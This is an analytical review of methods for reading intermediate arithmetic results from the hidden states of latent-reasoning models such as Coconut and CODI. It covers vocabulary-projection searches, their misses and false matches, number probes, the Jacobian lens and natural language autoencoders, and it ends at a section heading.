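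The template could also fail because the model leaves steps out. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained small CODI models on chains of calculations with only one possible sequence of intermediate results. The hidden states contained the whole sequence for chains of two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two results for longer chains.

Liang and Pan attribute this to steps that make earlier results irrelevant. In their task, each step multiplies the running total by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the new number is 25, the result is 1 when the previous total was even and 26 when it was odd. Nothing else about the earlier steps affects the later results, so retaining them would do little to help the model.

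CODI's counts fall in a similar way on longer word problems, but the same explanation may not apply there. Ordinary arithmetic doesn't reduce totals to remainders, so different totals stay different when multiplied by 25. If CODI drops early results in word problems too, it probably does so for another reason, such as having only six latent tokens.

Brauer and colleagues are optimistic about reading hidden states, but they find that on systems of equations, the computation over dots looks more like the model's ordinary single-pass computation spread over more positions than like a written solution. They base this on a visual comparison for a single task and don't claim that the computation over dots and the written solution follow different algorithms.

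### Where the views are compatible

The first two views conflict less than they seem to, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe's lower bound is on what the hidden states encode. A count can understate what a model encodes and still overstate what it uses. The two views differ on Dilgren and Wiegreffe's further claim that the model probably combines the intermediate results into its answer. On the second view, no count can establish this.

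The first and third views can both be right about the same model. Liang and Pan's CODI models kept every intermediate result on short chains and only the last few on long ones. The crab problem fits either view, depending on how much a method can differ from the reference before it counts as a different solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe would count adding three numbers at once as a compressed version of the expected solution. Someone who wants to know which calculations the model performs might say that the reference is wrong about one of them.

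Some of the disagreement also arises because researchers study different tasks. The evidence for parallel search comes mainly from logic puzzles, where many paths lead away from the starting point. A word problem like Carmen's offers fewer choices, so a model could keep several routes open in logic puzzles and follow a single route in word problems. But the same model can't do both at the same point in the same problem.

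Five questions divide the views:

1. How much do searches miss? The first view needs most failures on correct answers to be failures of the search. If better searches recovered few of the roughly 150 correct CODI answers without a known solution, the third view would gain ground.

2. How often do searches match by accident? A harder test than random solutions would use incorrect solutions that end in the right number.

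3. Does the model use the values that a search finds? Answering this takes interventions on the hidden states, such as activation patching.

4. Does the result extend to large general-purpose models? The counts come from small models that trained on the same kind of problem.

5. Does the model work through the steps in order? A match in the backtracking search shows only that the model could have done so.

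## Why searches miss solutions that the model encodes

The search finds no known solution in about 30 of Coconut's correct answers on GPT-2 and about 150 of CODI's. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined such failures and described three causes. The model may use a correct solution that isn't among the references, it may encode a number in a form the search doesn't recognise, or a single result may be missing from an otherwise complete solution.

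Each of the three causes is illustrated with one problem from Coconut on GPT-2, the model with the fewest failures. These examples show how the search can miss a solution, but how often each cause occurs is not reported, so it is uncertain how many of CODI's 150 failures the three causes explain.

### Equivalent solutions

In the crab problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The reference solution for the total is 40 − 4 = 36, 36 + 40 = 76, 36 + 10 = 46, 76 + 46 = 122. Coconut's top tokens at the second, fifth and seventh positions are 36, 46 and 122. 76 does not appear, but 40 ranks second at the sixth position, just before 122, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe infer that the model adds 40, 36 and 46 in a single step.

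This is plausible, but the lists can't quite establish it because they cover only the last layer. The model could add two of the numbers in a middle layer at the seventh position and the third number a few layers later, so the partial sum might never reach the last layer. Either way, the model has a correct method that the search counts as a failure.

The reference has four steps, and the model's solution has three. Adding more references could help, but MultiChain GSM8k-Aug doesn't include the model's solution because its alternatives all have the same number of steps as the original.

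Even a better source of alternatives would soon fall behind. Ignoring the order of numbers within a step, there are four ways to add a, b and c. One can add any of the three pairs first, or add all three numbers at once. For four numbers, it helps to sort the possibilities by what the last step adds:

- four single numbers (1 way)
- one pair and two single numbers (6 ways)
- two pairs (3 ways)
- a group of three and a single number (4 choices of group, each with 4 ways to add it, so 16)

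That makes 26. The same method gives 236 for five numbers. If every step has to add exactly two numbers, there are fewer possibilities:

| Numbers in the sum | All ways to add them | Adding two at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 26 | 15 |
| 5 | 236 | 105 |

If a reference adds five numbers two at a time, even a complete list of solutions with the same number of steps leaves out 131 of the 236 possible groupings. The same counts apply to multiplication, so Terry's yogurt bill, 2 × 30 ÷ 4 × 5, has 26 groupings if we treat dividing by 4 as multiplying by a quarter. These counts exclude changes of method, such as taking 60% of the employees instead of subtracting two groups from the total. The dataset has at most ten references per problem.

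A complete list would also make the search useless, because any solution can be written as one long expression with no intermediate results, such as (40 − 4) + (40 − 4 + 10) + 40 for the crab problem. If the search accepted this expression and didn't have to find numbers from the question, it would succeed whenever the model answered this problem correctly, whatever the latent tokens contained.

Researchers therefore need to limit how much one step may combine. Forward chaining already limits steps to two or three operands, which is enough for 36 + 46 + 40. The backtracking search could apply the same limit by merging neighbouring steps of each reference only when the merged step has at most three operands. Researchers could also ask a language model to judge whether the numbers in the lists form a valid solution, but it might be too lenient.

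### Percentages, decimals and split numbers

The second example is about a farm with 120 watermelons. Ashlyn takes the 30% that are ready for harvest, and two weeks later she takes 3/4 of the rest. The answer is the number still not ready, which is 21.

The reference solution begins with 30/100 of 120. Coconut's top two tokens at the first position include 30, but 100 doesn't appear anywhere. The question doesn't contain a 100 either, and no step produces one, so the search fails even when it can use numbers from the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the 30 probably represents 30%. If the search treated the 30 as 30%, it would find the whole solution.

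The 100 comes from how the percentage is written in the reference, and a model can work out 30% of 120 without it. Writing 0.3 instead wouldn't help, because the search uses the first non-zero piece of a split number. It would look for a 3 and reject the 30.

One-step solutions give a rough idea of how much this matters, because only numbers from outside the question can be missing from them. The search failed on 1 of 10 for Coconut and 4 of 13 for CODI. These samples are tiny, and one-step problems may involve more percentages and unit conversions than longer ones. Exempting common constants such as 100, 12 and 60 would be easy, and would show how many of CODI's 150 failures disappear.

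Numbers that take several tokens are harder to deal with because a projection can't display them in full. How many numbers this affects depends on the tokeniser. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, compare Llama 3, which has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, with Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into single digits. Llama 3 splits 1250 into 125 and 0. GPT-2's tokeniser is less regular, but it has single tokens for some larger numbers, such as 1440 and 2100.

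The search's rule for split numbers reduces misses but adds accidental matches. The search could never find 0.5 or, on Llama, 1250 without the rule, but the rule also counts any 5 as 0.5 and any 125 as 1250, 1251 or 125000.

For forward chaining, Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoid the problem by keeping only questions whose numbers are all different and take one token each. Only 460 of the 1,194 questions qualify. The other 734 contain a number split across several tokens, a repeated number, or both, and the backtracking counts include all of them.

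A search for digits would also miss numbers written as words. The third example, about recycling, gives its prices and quantities as "two", "three" and so on, and the fifth token in Coconut's first list is "Three".

### The missing 21

In the recycling problem, a can is worth two cents and a bottle three. Grayson goes through three cans and five bottles a week, and the task is to find what she earns in four weeks. The reference solution is 2 × 3 = 6, 3 × 5 = 15, 6 + 15 = 21, 21 × 4 = 84. Coconut answers correctly, and its lists contain everything except 21.

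Dilgren and Wiegreffe offer two explanations. The model may compute (6 + 15) × 4 in one step, which would make this another case like the crabs. Or it may encode 21 at the seventh position, where the projection shows 210 and 2100 instead.

Other lists contain relatives of this kind. In Bailey's allowance problem, 40 is the top token at the second position, and 400 and 4 rank fourth and fifth. In the crab problem, 136 is in the same list as 36. But in both cases the number itself comes first. The second explanation would require 21 to rank below its relatives and outside the top ten.

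Accepting relatives also makes it harder to tell solutions apart. In the recycling problem, 240 ranks third at the sixth position, and 60 ranks third just after the latent tokens. If 2100 can represent 21, then 240 can represent 24. Grayson earns 24 cents from cans and 60 cents from bottles over the four weeks, which also adds up to 84. The same lists would then support two different solutions.

### How models represent numbers

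Research on ordinary language models gives some reason to expect these relatives. Levy and Geva trained probes to read each digit of a number separately from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A probe places each digit d on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

so that 9 is next to 0. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 points was right less than 1% of the time.

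The models' mistakes are consistent with this. The sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833. Llama is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, which are much closer in value. When it adds between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors are in a single digit.

If Coconut stores digits separately too, numbers that share most of their digits with the right one should also score highly. That would fit Bailey's problem, where the list at the seventh position includes 140, 340, 440, 540 and 1440. One poorly encoded digit could then push the right number so far down the list that the search misses it, even though the hidden state contains most of the number.

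Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, describe number representations as a set of waves with different periods. A wave with period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, but a wave with period 7 tells them apart, and enough waves together identify the number. This may explain why a single circle did so badly in the earlier study. Their probe learns the amplitude a, phase φ and frequency f of each wave j, and gives every candidate number r from 0 to 999 the score

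score(r) = Σⱼ aⱼ · sin(φⱼ + fⱼ · r) · zⱼ

where z is a learned linear transformation of the hidden state. The number with the highest score is the probe's answer.

On numbers in ordinary text, this probe and a similar one were more than 90% accurate in most tests across the layers of six models. Most of the results below 80% came from the first and last layers, where information about a number is spread over many more features. The backtracking search uses only the last layer, which may suit it because vocabulary projection works best there, but a trained number probe would probably do better a few layers earlier.

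It is less clear whether GPT-2 and Llama still represent numbers this way after latent reasoning training. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave patterns in the number embeddings of most models it surveyed, but only weakly in OLMo 2 32B. Its probes scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so the structure was not an artefact of the probes. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic features are universal, but that whether numbers are also linearly separable depends on the training data, architecture, tokeniser and optimiser. Latent tokens also differ from the text inputs that these studies used.

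When a number is split into several pieces, the choice of reader can greatly affect how much of it is recovered. Štefánik and colleagues took the hidden state at the last piece of a long number in Llama 3.2 1B and tried to recover the piece before it. Their probe succeeded 99% of the time, while the tuned lens, a general-purpose reader that first applies a trained correction for each layer, succeeded about 50% of the time. The probe's accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three pieces.

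So a reader can miss half of what a hidden state contains. The backtracking search may miss a different share of split numbers, because the test used numbers that the model had just read, and a latent token that holds a newly computed 1250 may store it differently.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The search fails on both the crab and recycling solutions because it misses one of the three intermediate results in each. This makes the counts very sensitive to small gaps. If the search finds each of m intermediate results with probability p, and the misses are independent, it finds all of them with probability pᵐ.

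Running this calculation backwards gives the value of p that each observed count would imply. The table uses the setting that allows any known solution and question numbers.

| Steps | Intermediate results | Coconut: whole solution | Coconut: implied p | CODI: whole solution | CODI: implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 85% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 0.97 | 73% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3 | 79% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.79 |
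| 5 | 4 | 38% | 0.79 | 20% | 0.67 |

Coconut's 38% at five steps is what we would expect if the search found about four in five of the intermediate results.

Still, the scoring rule explains little of Coconut's decline. If p had stayed at its two-step value, the rate at five steps would be 96%, so the rule accounts for about 3 points of the 61-point drop from 99% to 38%. For CODI, it accounts for about half of the drop, 33 of 65 points.

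Although the five-step samples are small, p very likely does fall. Even the upper end of Coconut's 95% interval, 64%, corresponds to a p of only 0.89.

Undercounting may explain part of the fall. Longer solutions are more likely to include a percentage or a split number, and they have more equivalent forms while the number of references stays small. Some of the fall may also be real, because Coconut's training on GPT-2 adds no latent tokens for a fourth or fifth step. The model may then compute the later results at the answer position or not at all, and better methods of reading the latent tokens would not recover them.

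The calculation also depends on the misses being independent. Suppose the search finds a share s of whole solutions. If all the misses fall on the same problems, the share of individual results it finds is also s. If no two misses fall on the same problem, the share is

1 − (1 − s)/m

For Coconut at five steps, the search could therefore be finding anywhere from 38% to 85% of the intermediate results. The published counts are not enough to narrow this range.

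A share-of-steps score would give partial credit. For each reference solution, it would compute the fraction of intermediate results that the search finds in a valid order, and the problem would receive the highest fraction among its references. The crab and recycling solutions would each score 2/3 instead of zero. The watermelon solution would score 1, because the missing 100 is not an intermediate result.

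The current search can't compute this score because it never looks for 6 and 15 when 21 is missing. A modified version could record the miss, add 6 and 15 to the wanted list anyway, and require them to come before the step that uses 21.

Partial matches happen by chance much more often than complete ones, so random solutions would need to be scored the same way for comparison. It would also make sense to report the whole-solution rate alongside the new score, because a model that always encodes three of four results averages 75%, as does one that encodes all four in three quarters of problems and none in the rest.

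### Reading the middle layers

A better method for reading hidden states might recover results that vocabulary projection misses. Two candidates are the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens.

Both correct for the fact that a model may represent the same thing differently in different layers. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer by trying to match the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ and position t affects the last-layer state at the same position or a later one, t′. It averages this effect over many texts and positions:

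J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

It then multiplies a hidden state by this matrix before the usual projection:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is ordinary vocabulary projection. In the last few layers, the three methods give nearly the same lists. The backtracking search uses only the last layer, so changing the lens would hardly change its counts. Any gain would have to come from reading earlier layers as well.

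Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and applied the Jacobian lens to every layer at the last position. The first intermediate result, 21, ranked first about 70% of the way through the model. The second, 42, ranked first slightly later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. A search of the last layer alone would have found the answer but might well have missed both intermediate results.

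The same could happen in Coconut. The crab problem's partial sum might exist only in the middle layers at the seventh position, and the recycling problem's 21 might exist only in the middle layers at the position where the model produces 84.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, where each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts in all six sets. Its lead over vocabulary projection was small in two sets, including questions that chain two facts, and substantial in four, including arithmetic with several operations. The tuned lens came last. Because it is trained to predict the output, it tends to show the final answer early and rank intermediate results lower. It is therefore a poor choice for finding missing steps, although it was designed to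 improve on vocabulary projection.

The evidence for the Jacobian lens comes mainly from large Claude models. The outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) include a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how far the findings extend to small models, and they did not test latent reasoning models. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that the readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. A similar range in GPT-2 Small would cover roughly layers 5 to 11 of 12.

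A lens fitted to ordinary text may also give inaccurate readings of a model after further training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used the lens to track carries in addition problems. The researchers fitted it to a base model on 616 short texts, kept the same lens for later versions of the model, and separately checked how much the choice of decoder affected their results. Coconut and CODI would need a similar check, and probably a lens fitted to latent positions.

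The lens may work especially poorly for numbers. Among the countries, months, animals and number words Gurnee and colleagues tested, number words aligned least with their lens vectors. The basic lens is also limited to single tokens, so it wouldn't solve the problem of 1250, but their "template lens" might. It averages the hidden states that occur just before a given word would appear, which gives one vector for the whole word, however many tokens it has. It worked about equally well on concepts of one to four tokens, while the basic lens got much worse as length increased. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer.

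The other option, trained number probes, could read decimals and large numbers directly. But they need labelled examples, and the controls with random vectors and shuffled embeddings don't rule out that a probe does some of the arithmetic itself.

Reading more layers also makes accidental matches more likely. With all 12 layers of GPT-2, the search would cover 84 lists at the latent positions instead of seven. A higher count would mean little unless the same search rarely found random solutions.

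### Whether the counts are a lower bound

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from their error analysis that the counts are a lower bound. Every cause they describe makes the count too low, but accidental matches make it too high:

count = encoded solutions − misses + false matches

The count is a lower bound only if false matches don't outnumber misses. This assumption is safer for some models than for others.

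On GPT-2, the lower bound is much safer for CODI's 71% than for Coconut's 93%. Coconut has roughly 370 successes and 30 failures. Even if all the failures are misses, the count is too high once more than 30 of the successes, or 8%, are false. CODI also has roughly 370 successes, but it has about 150 failures. If all of those are misses, about 41% of its successes would have to be false before the count became too high.

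A large overcount for Coconut still looks unlikely. If only 85% of its correct answers encoded a known solution, the search would have to match more than half of the remaining answers by accident to reach 93%, even if it found all of the encoded solutions. When five random solutions are tried, at least one matches only 7% of the time. The rate is probably higher for solutions that end in the right answer, but it would have to be many times higher to explain an overcount of this size.

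For CODI, the larger uncertainty is how many of the 150 failures are cases where the model encodes a solution that the search misses. More than half of the failures are on problems with three steps or fewer, where equivalent solutions cause fewer problems. About 33 are on two-step problems, where the search needs only one intermediate result, plus any constant such as 100, if question numbers are allowed. Checking these 33 by hand would show whether CODI stores the result in a form that the search can't detect, uses another method, or doesn't store the result at the latent positions.

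## Why searches can find solutions that the model does not encode

In Carmen's problem, Coconut's seven lists contain the 30 and the 40 from the reference solution. They also contain 7, 15, 20, 25, 33, 35, 44, 50, 75, 80 and several other numbers. With so many to choose from, a search can find a solution that the model never worked out. Here is one:

3 × 5 = 15, 15 − 8 = 7, 7 × 10 = 70

This solution multiplies the number of crosswords by the minutes per sudoku, subtracts the number of sudokus, and multiplies the result by the minutes per crossword. It makes no sense, but it has three steps, uses each number in the question once and ends in the right answer. The first list contains 15 and the fourth contains 7, so the backtracking search would accept it if the search didn't have to find numbers from the question.

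Someone who has already seen the lists can pick an example to fit them, so this example doesn't show how often false matches happen. To measure that, researchers need to choose the wrong solutions before seeing the lists.

### How loosening a search adds false matches

Suppose that a number the model never computed still appears somewhere in the lists with probability q, and that a wrong solution needs m such numbers. If they appear independently, and we ignore their order, all of them appear with probability qᵐ. When the search tries R wrong solutions, the chance that at least one matches is

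1 − (1 − qᵐ)ᴿ

A larger k or more positions increases q, and so does counting any 5 as 0.5. More alternative solutions increase R, and free question numbers reduce m. The table applies the formula to three-step solutions, with values of q that are only illustrative:

| Search | m | R | q | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number required | 6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.07% |
| Question numbers allowed | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 9% |
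| Question numbers allowed, five solutions | 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 38% |
| The same, with longer lists | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 76% |

Real rates should be lower, because the order rule excludes some matches and alternative solutions to the same problem share many of their numbers. Still, allowing question numbers probably adds more risk than any other change, and it also raises the published counts the most.

Short solutions are the easiest to match by accident. Two-step problems, which need only one intermediate result when numbers from the question are allowed, make up more than 40% of the correct answers from both GPT-2 models. Coconut's 99% on these problems is weaker evidence of encoding than it seems, because the search has to find only one number among up to 70 tokens, and each alternative solution may add another number that counts as a match.

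### The random solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried five random solutions per problem and found at least one match only 2% to 8% of the time. But these solutions come from other problems, so their numbers rarely match those in the question. A search that allows question numbers can skip 10, 3, 5 and 8 in Carmen's reference solution and look for only two numbers. If a random three-step solution starts from 12, 7, 45 and 6, the search can't skip any of them and has to find six numbers. The table above gives 9% for two numbers and 0.07% for six. The real difference is smaller because numbers like 2 and 10 appear in many questions, but random solutions still benefit much less from the looser setting than reference solutions do.

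The random solutions' answers rarely fit the problem either. The published pseudocode stops if "final_answer" is not in the top ten at the answer position, but the paper doesn't specify which answer that is for a random solution. If it is the answer to the problem the model is solving, every random solution passes this check when the model is correct, and the low match rate reflects what is in the latent tokens. If it is the random solution's own answer, most random solutions probably fail before the search checks any latent tokens.

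If the check uses the random solution's own answer, the low overall match rate could hide a high rate of false matches among solutions that pass. The published rate of about 1% for a single random solution would fit either 2% of random solutions passing and half of those matching, or 10% passing and a tenth of those matching. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's released code should show which answer the check uses.

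The baseline supports the paper's narrow conclusion that the lists can't represent arbitrary solutions, but it doesn't show how often the search would accept a wrong solution to the same question.

### Wrong solutions to the same question

A stricter control would build wrong solutions from the question's own numbers. For each problem, a program could generate calculations with the same number of steps and the same final answer as the reference, discard the valid ones, and pick five at random before anyone looks at the lists. The wrong solutions would then also get matches from the question's numbers, and they would pass the answer check as often as the reference does. If the reference still matched much more often, the difference would have to come from the intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't report such a control.

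Researchers could also test mistakes that a person might make, such as swapping the times in Carmen's problem: 10 × 8 = 80, 5 × 3 = 15, 80 + 15 = 95. Coconut's lists contain both 80 and 15. Because 95 is the wrong answer, a fair test would skip the answer check for both this solution and the reference. A match would be harder to interpret, since the model may have computed 10 × 8 while considering several pairings but is less likely to have computed 15 − 8.

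How much would such a control change the counts? Suppose the search misses nothing, but also matches a share f of the problems where the model encodes no known solution. If the model encodes a known solution in a share e of its correct answers, then

count = e + (1 − e) · f, so e = (count − f) / (1 − f)

| f | e for Coconut on GPT-2 (count 93%) | e for CODI on GPT-2 (count 71%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 68% |
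| 30% | 90% | 59% |
| 50% | 86% | 42% |

Misses would raise these shares again, and CODI has more failures that could be misses.

Another way to catch a false match is to edit the question. If Carmen solves 9 sudokus instead of 8, 40 should become 45 under the reference solution, and 7 should become 6 under the nonsense solution. Forward chaining uses edits like this, but its most lenient setting can let wrong steps through. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, so Izzy has 17. The question also contains a 10, and 5 + 22 − 10 also equals 17. Changing 22 to 23 turns both results into 18, so the wrong step passes this edit. It fails the other two, which change the 5 and the 10. Forward chaining would accept the wrong step if it required one pass out of three, but not if it required two.

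### Correct and wrong answers

The answer check also affects Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main evidence, the contrast between correct and wrong answers. About half of the wrong answers fail it, so the search never reaches their latent tokens. To leave these out, we divide:

rate among answers that pass = rate among all wrong answers / share that pass

For Coconut on GPT-2, this is 36% / 46.5%, or 77%. The table also includes the two Llama models, using the full range of published rates, 24% to 36%. These rates are again assumed to be shares of all wrong answers.

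| Model | Wrong answers | Pass the check | Found, of all wrong answers | Found, of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | 793 | 369 (46.5%) | 36% | 77% |
| CODI on GPT-2 | 675 | 337 (49.9%) | 24% | 48% |
| Coconut on Llama | 759 | 425 (56.0%) | 24–36% | 43–64% |
| CODI on Llama | 511 | 275 (53.8%) | 24–36% | 45–67% |

The rate among wrong answers that pass is therefore between 43% and 77%, much closer to the rate for correct answers. For the Llama models, the search finds a known solution in 65% to 71% of correct answers, so the remaining gap could be as large as 28 points or close to zero.

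The reference solution may still have a lot to do with getting the answer right. Many wrong answers that pass the check may be near misses, as in Bailey's problem, where the correct answer ranked sixth. If the model ranks the correct answer highly because it has done most of the correct calculation, we would expect to find the solution in these cases. By setting aside the wrong answers that fail the check, we may be excluding the cases where the model lacked the solution.

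But the correct answer can also appear in the top ten by chance. Coconut's candidates for Carmen's answer include 70, 80, 90 and 110, so a round number of roughly the right size has a fair chance of being on the list. A better comparison would skip the answer check for both correct and wrong answers, match the problems by number of steps, and subtract the match rate for wrong solutions to the same question.

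### Control tasks for probes

Unlike vocabulary projection, a probe may do some of the arithmetic itself. Suppose a hidden state contains only the 10 and the 3 from Carmen's question. A probe trained on thousands of products might output 30, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had already multiplied the two numbers.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe is learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. For a probe that predicts a word's part of speech, the control task gives each word a random label that stays the same throughout the dataset. The model should not encode these random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If accuracy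 is high but selectivity is low, the probe may be learning the task itself.

An arithmetic version could give each pair of factors a random number, so that 10 and 3 always go with 47. A probe that predicts 47 has learned to look up the label from the factors. However, a low score on this task wouldn't rule out that the probe multiplies the factors itself. A probe too weak to memorise random labels might still learn to multiply roughly, because multiplication follows a rule. Running the same probe on an early layer would help, because the model has read the factors by then but probably hasn't multiplied them yet.

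### Natural language autoencoders

The same concern is stronger for activation verbalizers, because a language model that describes hidden states can also solve problems and invent explanations. A common way to train one is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced this method.

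It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a text z, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into a hidden state. Training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains why this indirect test is needed. Nobody knows what a hidden state encodes, so researchers can't check a description of it directly, but they can check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the hidden state.

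The verbalizer and the reconstructor first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor. The reconstruction score typically rises from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, where 0 means no better than predicting the average hidden state and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

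This reward doesn't require a description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things that the hidden state doesn't encode. They also trained verbalizers on randomised labels, much as in a control task, but only to choose how strongly to feed in the hidden state.

Descriptions were more reliable about the general themes of the text the model was reading than about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Descriptions may therefore be less reliable for arithmetic, where an intermediate result is a specific detail. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true.

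Still, the descriptions sometimes get numbers right. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 491 to an arithmetic problem, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method, which traces how internal features influence the output, supported this.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims of four released autoencoders against the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 93% of claims for Qwen2.5 7B and 76% for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the researchers' own training runs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. The judge compared claims only with the text, so it may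 have counted some true claims about the model's computation as unsupported.

The descriptions also contained real information. Lek and colleagues gave another language model either the right description or one for a closely related text with a different answer. For example, the two texts might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The right description made the correct answer more likely, and this advantage grew early in training. This comparison is stricter than one with an unrelated text, just as wrong solutions to the same problem are a stricter control than solutions to other problems.

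A verbalizer may only need to recover the text of a maths problem to report its solution. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection, known as text inversion, that a model that learned to predict nearby words can answer by reproducing the text the original model is processing. A verbalizer that recovers Carmen's question this way could then solve the problem itself and report 30 and 40.

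### The test on competition problems

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (June 2026) tests the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 problems from US middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. Each prompt contains ten examples followed by the problem repeated five times, and the model has to answer immediately. The verbalizer receives a single hidden state from the last position before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the layers. It does not receive the question or the answer.

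Gemma solved only 15% of the problems this way and Llama 18%, so the evaluation focuses on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every description on several criteria, three of which concern the reasoning. The scale also has two grades below the three in this table, for descriptions with nothing relevant or only noise.

| Criterion | Ambiguous | Lax | Strict |
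|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Mentions a possible method | Makes it reasonably clear that the model used this method | Spells out the method step by step |
| Values | Mentions some possible intermediate values | Makes it reasonably clear that the model computed these values | Gives the calculations clearly and in full |
| Coherence | Contains pieces that might lead to the output | Makes the main line of thinking reasonably clear | Gives a fully worked solution, right or wrong |

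The graders agreed less about values than about method or coherence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59, 0.73 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A description can do well on one criterion and badly on another. When Gemma correctly answered that an octagon has 20 diagonals, the description included the formula n(n − 3)/2 but neither of its intermediate values, 5 and 40. It earned Lax for method and no credit for values. One of the best descriptions, from a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), included the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2.

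Few descriptions were this good. These are the results on the 123 easiest problems:

| The description... | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles it out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

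Qwen2.5's descriptions were nearly useless.

As with the backtracking search, correct answers do much better than wrong ones. Across all the problems, Gemma's descriptions contain hints of relevant reasoning for 54% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The gap is also 44 points (90% and 46%) among descriptions that predict the model's answer, a comparison that allows for the possibility that correct answers are easier to predict from the hidden state. The gap could still come from invented reasoning, since a correct answer is easier to explain than a wrong one.

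A good overall reconstruction score wouldn't show that the numbers in a description are right, because an autoencoder could score well and still miss changes in a problem's numbers, which intermediate results depend on. The evaluation compared each autoencoder with a constant guess, the average hidden state across the problems, and Qwen's did worse than this guess. The researchers then varied only the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys, and all three autoencoders did worse than the average across the variants. Gemma's picked up some of the change in price, Llama's picked up less, and Qwen's seemed to miss it.

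Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote fake descriptions from the problem statements, without access to any hidden states. A single fake usually led to worse reconstruction than a real description, but the best of ten fakes led to equally good reconstruction. The real descriptions may therefore contain something that a typical fake lacks, but the verbalizer could still have invented the reasoning.

A separate tool that answers questions about the hidden states of Qwen3 8B showed clearer signs of inventing solutions. When it had access to the hidden states over the problem text, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer, and it did so just as often when the model itself was badly wrong. Without that access, it sometimes solved a different problem. For example, when asked about a model that was dividing 128 students into teams of eight, it explained that 32 ÷ 8 = 4.

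The best argument that the hidden states encode some of the values is how badly the autoencoders' descriptions garble the problems. In one problem, 12 boy scouts and 3 leaders each need 3 bottles of water, and Gemma correctly answers 45. The description mentions students, class representatives and points, but not scouts, leaders, water or the number 12. Yet it contains the intermediate result, 15, several times. If the verbalizer had only this garbled version to work from, the 15 would be hard to explain unless the hidden state encoded it.

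However, the verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down, since its output is limited in length and need not repeat the question. It could then add 12 and 3 itself, or guess 15 from the answer. According to the evaluation, some intermediate values are plausibly "really there", but it is hard to distinguish reading a value from computing it.

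## Whether the model uses the values that are found

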